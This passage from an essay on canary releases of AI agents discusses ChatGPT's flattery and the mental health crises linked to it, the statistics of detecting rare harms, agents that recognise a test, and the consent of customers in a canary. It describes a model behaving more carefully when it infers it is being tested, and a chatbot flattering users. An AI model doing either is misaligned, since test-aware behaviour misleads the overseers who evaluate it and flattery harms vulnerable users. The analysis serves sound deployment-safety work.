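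Some of the harm from ChatGPT's flattery was slow and rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update alone. In some cases, the effects lasted for weeks or months, longer than a short A/B test would run.

After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of such a rate, and someone would have to look for the signs. The GPT-5 System Card describes emotional dependency and distress as hard to measure, partly because they seem to be rare.

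### Agents that recognise a test

A model might behave differently when it recognises a test. A canary has an advantage over an ordinary test suite because its customers and their requests are real, but it can still contain clues. For example, if a payment service rejects every payment above $50, a capable model could in principle infer that it is under temporary restrictions and take more care than it would later.

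No number of clean requests corrects for this, because the formulas assume the agent will keep behaving as it did during the canary. The shop can avoid needless clues, for example by keeping the word "canary" out of everything the model reads. It should also keep checking random samples of the agent's work after the full release.

### The consent of canary users

In a canary release, a few people bear the risk of a test that mainly benefits others. The shop bears the loss if its agent overpays a claim, but the customer bears it if the agent refuses a valid one. One can reasonably object that the shop is experimenting on these customers without asking them.

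The best reply is that someone has to be first. An immediate full release would expose every customer to the new version's faults. In a random canary, each customer has a 1% chance of being among the first, and the others benefit from what the shop learns, so everyone's risk is lower than in a full release. This argument doesn't justify a canary when the shop could have found the fault with another week of testing, or when the old version works perfectly well. It also fails if the same people always go first.

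The shop could also make up for wrongly refused refunds by having staff review every refusal during the canary and promptly pay the affected customers, with something extra for their trouble. This would not work for a leaked address or a mental health crisis.

Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but produces a biased sample. As a compromise, the shop could tell all customers that it tries out new versions on randomly chosen people, and let anyone opt out. The sample would stay nearly representative if few people opted out, though dishonest customers might be more likely to do so.

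OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised an "alpha" phase that some users could opt into, but described this as an addition to its testing, not a replacement for A/B tests.

Consent also doesn't protect everyone. The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the least able to judge that risk, and an agent that sends emails or handles other people's data can harm people who were never asked. For an agent that issues refunds of up to $50, selecting customers at random seems fair if they get notice, an opt-out and compensation. If a hospital's agent changed prescriptions, each patient in the canary should agree individually, and a doctor should still approve every change.
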